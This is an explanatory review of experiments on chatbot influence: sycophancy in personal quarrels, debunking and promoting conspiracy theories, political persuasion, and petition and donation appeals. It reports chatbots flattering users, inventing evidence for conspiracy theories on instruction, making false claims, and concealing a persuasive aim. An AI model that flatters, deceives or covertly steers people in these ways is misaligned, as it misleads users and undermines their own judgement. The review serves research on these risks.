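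The effect of personal details is easier to interpret because the researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot could see a participant's details and answers. When it could, 77.7% of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it could not, a difference of about four percentage points (interval from just above zero to eight). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger for commercial chatbots, which may remember hundreds of earlier conversations. Telling the chatbot to suggest specific steps, or to follow good practice in therapy, made no detectable difference to how many people followed its advice.

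### Well-being after the conversation

The researchers combined several questionnaires on mood, sleep, symptoms and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting point, than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and no longer detectable.

Luettgau and colleagues also write that both kinds of conversation raised well-being for a short time. If so, the brief dip may only mean that talking about a problem cheered people less than talking about a hobby, not that it upset them.

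Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

The researchers also counted the people who got clearly worse on short tests for depression and anxiety. About 6 to 8% did, or well over a hundred of those who had asked for personal advice. But the share was similar among people who had talked about hobbies, so most of those who got worse after asking for advice would probably have done so anyway.

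The comparison can't rule out rare harm. Only about 240 people in the hobby group answered the follow-up, so the trial could easily have missed a rise in harm of two or three percentage points. Every group also used a chatbot, so a harm common to all chatbot conversations would not show up.

### Filtered replies and a general sample

The chatbot in this trial was safer than the one the public used. A second model checked every reply for harmful advice before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any reply that failed. Without this filter, 22 participants (about 1%) would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

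That 1% may be too low. The researchers trained the filter on ratings from doctors, counsellors and career coaches, whose agreement with one another was only slight to fair. They dropped the least consistent raters and the examples that raters disagreed on, so the filter learned mainly from clear cases and may have let doubtful advice through.

Participants also knew they were talking to an AI system and had been told to treat its advice with caution. They came from the general population, not from clinics, and mostly raised fairly minor problems. The trial is good evidence that one filtered conversation does the typical adult no lasting harm, but it provides almost no evidence about people in a crisis.

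The researchers also had a language model rate the chatbot's replies for sycophancy. Overall sycophancy was not clearly related to whether people followed the advice, but a later, unplanned analysis found that people followed it more often when the chatbot had flattered them. The researchers didn't assign participants to a flattering chatbot, so the trial can't show whether flattery was the reason.

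### Three experiments on quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often ordinary chatbots take the user's side, then assigned people to a chatbot that agreed with them. For the first part, they gave 11 language models general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

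The paper's best-known figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of the gaps on the three sets of texts, which were 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. If so, it is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view.

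The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, which answered eight times. Half the participants in each experiment got replies that approved of their behaviour, and the rest got replies that disapproved. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves.

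| Experiment | Participants | What else the researchers varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | Warm or machine-like style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel | 801 | Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | Nothing | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The last two columns show how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed author changed these effects detectably. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

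In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though apologising to an imaginary person has no real consequences.

The live chat study is the best guide to ordinary use, partly because its sycophantic chatbot approved of users about as often as commercial systems do. It also had the smallest effects. Dividing them by the spread of scores implied by the confidence intervals gives effect sizes of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.3 for willingness to repair.

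People may be harder to sway about their own quarrels because they remember more than they type. On the other hand, the researchers asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, which people could still see differently. They did this partly to avoid distressing anyone, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. Someone in the middle of a bitter divorce might have firmer views, and more to lose if a chatbot strengthened them.

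Cheng and colleagues measured all of this straight after the reply or the conversation and report no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the participants still felt more in the right the next morning, or whether fewer of them apologised. In the depression megastudy, the average effect on agency fell by more than half within four weeks, and the self-righteousness could fade just as fast. It could still do damage before then if the person sends an angry message that evening.

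### Approval compared with disapproval

The experiments measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, but not how much each one changes people's views. If people who talked to nobody would rate themselves 4.7 for being in the right, an approving chatbot might raise this to 5.2 and a disapproving one might lower it to 4.2. Or approval might change nothing, and the whole one-point gap might come from people being swayed by criticism they had not expected. The live chat results are consistent with both explanations.

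Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. That is a reasonable objection to a neutral chatbot, but it does not apply to a group that has no conversation. Also, nobody judged who was right in the real quarrels discussed in the live chat, as readers had done for the imagined ones, so some participants may have heard criticism they did not deserve.

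In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in Science in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions the human responses used for comparison. The main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where humans flatter too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathic and put people off using it.

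In a reply under the same title, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single standard of comparison is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, assistants and neutral outsiders. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect a chatbot to be impartial. Judgements from paid online raters gave similar results. They leave open whether friends would agree more or less than strangers do.

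Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots are more sycophantic than people, but it does not affect the three experiments, which compared one kind of reply with another and needed no human baseline.

### A neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) reports later experiments that did include a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote this chatbot's replies without instructions to take a side, and a second step removed any approving phrases. In one experiment with 1,099 people, compared with the neutral chatbot, a single conversation with a sycophantic one did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective.

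Cheng and colleagues did not measure blame or perspective-taking, so this result does not contradict theirs. But if approval made people much surer they were right, some of that certainty should show up as blame. The result makes it more likely that the disapproving chatbot caused a good part of the gap in the live chat.

Another experiment, with 592 people, did find small effects of approval. After describing a personal situation to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand it would take more effort (effect size 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had talked about it enough (0.26). Trauma debriefing is similarly suspected of displacing conversations with family and friends. The evidence is indirect here too, because the researchers asked what people expected, not whom they talked to afterwards.

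### Warning labels

If a chatbot's approval distorts people's judgement, a warning might help them discount it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who discussed a conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner disclosed only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

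The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by between 0.11 and 0.18. None of the banners detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The confidence intervals for feeling in the right allow a reduction of up to about 0.2, so a small benefit is still possible. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence the sycophancy had that a warning could remove.

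### Decisions after an ordinary conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a comparison without a conversation, which the quarrel experiments lacked. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as sharing three dollars with a stranger, investing money or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before completing some tasks, they then talked for about three minutes to a chatbot that either had an ordinary level of sycophancy or was instructed to make them confident in their leaning. They completed the other tasks without a conversation.

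Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's side, but the conversation still moved people away from their first leaning. In the sharing task, for example, some people lean towards giving a lot and others towards giving little or nothing. Averaged over all 30 tasks, the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot than after no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the conversation would widen the gap.

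The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but did not detectably widen it compared with no conversation. So sycophancy had an effect in the direction that Cheng and colleagues found, but in these tasks the useful information in the conversation outweighed it. People's answers also became more accurate in tasks with a correct solution.

The finding probably does not fully apply to quarrels. A chatbot can explain how a tax band works, but its only information about an argument between two sisters is what one of them has typed, so it has less to offer that could outweigh its agreement. People also have more pride at stake in a quarrel than in a tax calculation. Agreement can mislead people even on impersonal tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an experiment with 557 people, as evidence that AI may strengthen the habit of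 looking only for support for one's first guess.

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest. Conlon and Schwardmann used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but they also sent the opening messages of their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and the newer ones were no more sycophantic.

### Effects on self-view

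*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined a broader self-judgement than whether someone feels right about one quarrel. In its three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that agreement from a chatbot raised people's opinion of themselves relative to others.

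Personal conversations have not had the same effect so far. In the longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed situations in which they had acted unwisely or were thinking of doing so, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After twelve conversations over three weeks, they rated themselves against the average person. Self-ratings were not significantly higher among those who had used a sycophantic chatbot than among those who had used a neutral one (effect size 0.06). There was weak evidence that the sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves higher relative to people they knew (0.11), but the difference could be due to chance. Their intellectual humility was also no lower.

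## Chatbot conversations that raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories

The chatbots in the quarrel experiments influenced people by taking sides on their behaviour. In other experiments, chatbots have argued about a factual claim, usually a conspiracy theory. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, Science, 2024) reports an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to talk them out of it. The paper originally gave the number of believers as 2,190. Their belief fell by about 20% and had not measurably recovered two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and so were almost immune to evidence.

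### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone whose rating was below 50. A computer then assigned the rest to discuss either their theory or a neutral topic with the model in three rounds of messages. All of them knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, they rated the sentence again.

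The model received each participant's explanation and rating before the conversation, so it could address that person's own evidence. Someone who thinks the 9/11 attacks were staged because burning jet fuel can't melt steel might learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. A general leaflet about 9/11 might never mention steel, and a sceptical friend might not know the answer.

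In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Most people still believed their theory, but less firmly. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed it ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief fell even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but only by about 6 points.

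Costello and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.15 and 0.79. It is misleading to compare these with results from depression trials, where they would be very large. Everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so the initial scores were close together, and dividing the change by this small spread produces a large effect size. The change in points is a better guide.

The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, average belief changed by 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The immediate effects of the ten-minute depression programmes faded much faster.

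This persistence also makes politeness a less likely explanation. Participants could easily guess which view the chatbot was arguing for, but someone who had lowered their rating only to be agreeable had little reason to keep it lower two months later.

The conversations also slightly lowered belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points immediately afterwards.

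### The correction

In 2026, Science published an expression of concern about the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had found they did not apply the screening rules exactly as the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. They reported that a corrected analysis gave similar results.

They published the corrected data that September in the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and they still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The detailed figures above come from the original version, so they may be slightly off.

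The errors don't seem to threaten the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Facts and evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand concluded in *Just the facts* (2025) that the conversations worked mainly because the chatbot presented relevant facts and evidence. They tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants to examine other possible explanations, such as the chatbot's patience and politeness or people's perception of a machine as impartial. The effect persisted after most of the changes they made.

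In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot's arguments reduced belief even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so trust in machines can't fully explain the effect. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A conversation that answered participants' specific claims lowered their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong. Tailoring the arguments to participants' values worked no better than tailoring the information.

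In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot claims they examined as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

### Conspiracy theories about breaking events

If chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories mainly by presenting facts, they should be less effective when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of two shootings: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After the first shooting, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives.

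The 472 participants in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment all suspected a conspiracy. Half discussed their suspicion with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue against it. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the rest debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Compared with the debate about pets, the conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. People who read the list could also guess its purpose, so the second comparison is another reason to doubt that politeness explains the effect. That comparison also suggests that facts work better when they answer a person's own argument.

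The effect was about half as large as in the 2024 study. One reason may be that the new study also included people who were only half convinced, whose belief could not fall as far.

The chatbot's arguments changed with the evidence available. When it discussed the assassination attempt on Trump, it relied less on facts than it did when discussing older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked questions and recommended credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the chatbot used close to its usual mix of arguments. The experiments didn't assign these strategies at random, so they can't show which of them persuaded people.

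Lower suspicion also doesn't always mean greater accuracy when the facts are still coming in. The chatbot had instructions to argue against a conspiracy whatever the truth turned out to be, and in 34 conversations it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations made little difference to the immediate results. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may involve real conspiracies.

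The follow-ups asked about new events instead of the original ones, so they can't show how long the first change lasted. Two months after the attempt on Trump, a second gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second incident (odds ratio 0.52), but that result came from only 270 people, and the researchers had not preregistered the experiment.

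The larger, preregistered follow-up, about a month after the Kirk experiment, was less encouraging. The conversation had made no detectable difference to suspicions about a shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers adjusted for which participants returned, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

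### Arguing for the theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked whether a chatbot can also talk people into a conspiracy theory. The latest version reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The first three, with 2,724 people, used GPT-4o.

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A computer then assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Choosing undecided people made the comparison fair, because any difference between persuading sceptics and dissuading believers might have come from the kind of person instead of the direction of the argument. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

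The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its normal safeguards, and the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The typical conversation took about five minutes. Average belief started at 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards followed its instructions just as reliably and had similar effects.

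| Model | Instructions about evidence | Change after arguing for | Change after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent it | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | May invent it | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o | Must be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | May invent it | +20.9 | −18.5 |

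The last three rows come from the fourth experiment, which used some of the most advanced models at the time. Claude was better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them, but the three models averaged about 20 points in each direction. They moved people further than GPT-4o did, perhaps because they are more capable. But they also wrote about twice as much as ordinary GPT-4o, and the participants were about ten years younger on average than in the first two experiments, so the larger effect may have other causes.

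These experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues point out that belief had hardly changed in such groups in earlier work, and in the 2024 study it fell by only 1 to 3%. Some participants may still have given the answer the chatbot argued for. That would exaggerate both effects, but there is no obvious reason it would exaggerate one more than the other.

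### Large changes of belief

The average changes were similar in size but distributed differently. In the first experiment, belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of people when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small rise in belief, as if people had concluded that it might be partly true.

This could mean that the truth has an advantage when people change their minds completely. The rating scale may also be partly responsible. The average starting point was above 50, so more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

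Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the chatbot had not discussed, also rose after it promoted one theory and fell after it debunked one, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

People did not seem to notice when the chatbot was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, and found it no more biased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose slightly more when it promoted a theory. However, the paper reports better ratings for the debunking chatbot across all four experiments combined, which contradicts its abstract.

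People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Accuracy instructions and refusals

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whether it was promoting or debunking a conspiracy theory. The effect of promotion on belief fell by more than 60%, to 4.6 points, while the effect of debunking hardly changed.

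Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot did not promote the theory. This happened in 15% of cases, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. The paper presents them as the main reason for the reduction, but its figures imply they account for only about half of it. The rest came from weaker persuasion when the chatbot argued for the theory.

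Accurate statements can still mislead. A chatbot arguing that there was a cover-up might describe real cases of government secrecy and leave out the evidence about the case in question. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, so checking each sentence for errors would miss much of the harm.

In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, even without an extra instruction to be accurate. When instructed to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed that instruction in 88 to 97% of conversations. More than 80% of the claims Gemini and Grok made for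 the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's and 4% of GPT-5.2's.

The contrast suggests that developers can prevent much of this harm, and that some had not done so at the time of the experiment. The risk also depends on someone telling the chatbot to mislead. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia.

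### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants were also asked to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it, but nobody published anything.

Debunking a theory clearly changed people's willingness to post about it more than promoting it did. After the chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion willing to post in support rose by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. The rise was even smaller with Gemini.

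Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims they might have to defend in public. If so, a person's private belief can change a good deal without much effect on what they say to others, at least on the same day. The finding also limits what belief ratings, including those in the 2024 study, can show about behaviour.

### How long an induced belief lasts

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false beliefs immediately. First, participants whom the chatbot had tried to convince read that it had probably given them false information. Then they had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

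One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and initially rated their belief at 49. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the idea, then fell to 10 after the correction.

The result shows that people can give up such a belief within minutes, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction came immediately, dealt with the same claims and began with an admission that the chatbot had probably misled them. Someone who hears a false story from a chatbot at home may never get a correction, or may get one weeks later from a source they distrust.

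Because everyone received the correction, the experiments can't show how much of the induced belief would have remained after a week or two months. Some of it plausibly would have, since debunking has a lasting effect and both kinds of conversation persuade people with what look like facts. But people who have given up a false theory will often find support for their new view in ordinary news and reference works, whereas people who have just adopted one may come across evidence against it. These new believers might also look for websites that agree with them, which could strengthen their belief.

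The participants were also undecided at the start, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot could convince someone who considers a theory absurd or make a firm believer more certain.

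## Political opinions, petitions and donations after one chatbot conversation

A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory can usually rely on evidence, because the theory is either true or false. Many political questions, such as how much nurses should earn, have no correct answer, but a short conversation can still change people's opinions on them. These changes fade faster than the fall in conspiracy beliefs did. Researchers have also measured what people do straight after talking to a chatbot, including how many sign a real petition and how much they give to charity.

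### Opinions on 707 issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues, from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

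Compared with the control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position. Those who had disagreed with it at first moved 15.2 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more. The researchers report that conversation had a 41% larger effect than the message for GPT-4o and a 52% larger effect for GPT-4.5, although 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.

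In both cases, reading a message for about a minute had two-thirds of the effect of the conversation. The conversations presumably contained more text than the messages, so their advantage may come from the extra arguments rather than the exchange itself. Smaller studies had found no such advantage.

A month later, the researchers again asked people who had talked to GPT-4o for their opinions. The initial shift had been about nine points, and between three and four points remained (36% in one set of conversations and 42% in another). The effect may fade faster than it did with conspiracy theories because people who change their minds about taxes or immigration soon hear the other side again from politicians, newspapers and friends.

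### More facts, less accuracy

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective strategy, giving as many facts and as much evidence as possible, moved opinions by 10.6 points. The simple instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" moved them by 8.3 points. Two methods from psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and in deep canvassing the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

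Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. But the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded people most, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

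False claims may still be no more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told another model, Llama 3.1, to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the study with several universities, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material, which would make the errors a by-product of trying to persuade.

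This doesn't help the person talking to the chatbot, who can't easily tell which claims are wrong. It also means a developer can't make a chatbot less persuasive just by making it more accurate.

### Voters in three elections

Opinions about presidential candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, reports experiments run before elections in three countries. According to a summary of the results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris two months before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the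 effect of television-style advertisements that other researchers had tested in earlier US elections.

In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The Americans may have been harder to persuade because nearly all of them already had a firm opinion of Trump.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and calculated how much of each person's shift during the conversation remained. They found that 34% did, or 25% if everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original opinion. The usual summary is that about a third of the effect remained, which makes the evidence sound more direct than it is.

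A simpler method, which makes full use of the random assignment, is to compare people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with people who talked to the pro-Trump one. By this method, an estimated 26% of the effect remained, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues argue that the simpler method is too weak to detect an effect that has shrunk so much, and their simulations support this. Their own method is correlational, though, so the American data alone are not strong evidence that the effect lasted. If a quarter to a third of it did remain, the most successful conversations still had an effect of about one point after a month.

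The participants volunteered for a survey, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. In an election, most people could ignore such a chatbot. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee also objected that the researchers had not measured any real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The participants said how they intended to vote, but nobody knows what they did on election day.

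### Counting real signatures

Two British experiments published in April 2026 did measure behaviour. They involved 14,779 people, about 3,000 of whom took part in both. A computer assigned each participant a cause, such as protecting trees, reforming the voting system or ending the suffering of mother pigs. Every cause had a real petition from a campaign group.

Participants then talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the chatbot tried to persuade them to sign the petition, and it had instructions not to reveal this aim. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

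Afterwards, a window opened inside the survey where participants could sign by entering their name and email address. The researchers did not store these details. The software sent them to the petition's website, so each signature put a person's name on a live petition. This is better evidence of behaviour than the AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, which relied on people's own reports of what they had done.

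The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about recycling.

In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could donate any part of it to the group behind the petition. The conversations increased these donations as well.

The second experiment tested eight ways of getting people to act. In one, the chatbot used vivid images to arouse sympathy or anger; in another, it helped people plan exactly when and how they would sign; in a third, it asked them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing. In the most successful version, the chatbot could use any combination of the methods. Every method worked, with increases of 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so the choice of method mattered much less than having the conversation.

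The second experiment also used newer models and some different causes, so the methods may not be the reason its effect was larger.

These are large effects on a small action. Signing is free and takes less than a minute, and participants were asked to sign straight after the chatbot's appeal, before they had time to reconsider or forget. Some may have seen signing as part of the job they were being paid to do. Others may have signed out of politeness, though people are probably less willing to give a campaign group their real name for that reason than to tick a higher number on a scale. The result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to join a protest the following weekend.

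### Changing minds and getting people to act

The April 2026 experiments found no evidence that the conversations that changed the most minds also produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, some of the eight methods hardly changed people's support for the petition, while the best raised it by 0.25 standard deviations, but all eight produced a substantial number of extra signatures.

Opinions and actions may still be related. With about 1,000 people assigned to each method, chance could move each estimate for signing by three or four percentage points in either direction. The estimates for the eight methods lay within 7.5 points of each other, so a weak correlation would be hard to see. The comparison is also between methods, so it can't show whether individuals who became more supportive were also more likely to sign.

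Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat a change in opinion as a measure of what people will do. As in the Science study, conversations changed opinions more when they gave people facts, but the researchers found no sign that facts had the same effect on petition signatures.

Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it.

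Suppose a man thinks a petition to protect trees is pointless and rates his support at 2 out of 7. A chatbot tells him how much woodland Britain has lost, and he raises his rating to 4, but he is still lukewarm and does not sign. A woman already rates her support at 7, the maximum, but has never got round to signing a petition. The chatbot gives her a reason to do it now, and she signs. A survey of opinions would detect the change in him but miss the chatbot's effect on her.

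The researchers checked the effect of the rating scale's upper limit and concluded that it did not account for the difference, even though it leaves strong supporters little room to become more supportive. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues report, chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among the other candidate's supporters, but people's stated likelihood of voting rose mostly when the chatbot argued for the candidate they already preferred. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. Talking to the opposing chatbot made no detectable difference to either group's likelihood of voting.

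A conversation may therefore have more influence on what people do when they are already inclined to do it. That could also be true of harmful actions, but these experiments tested nothing more serious than petitions and small donations.

### Chatbots against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 fundraisers from Appco UK, a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a fundraiser or Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which. The control group had a conversation on an unrelated topic. All participants then received a £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to Save the Children.

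Compared with the control group, people who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude raised the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points over the fundraisers, and most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked well in the petition experiments.

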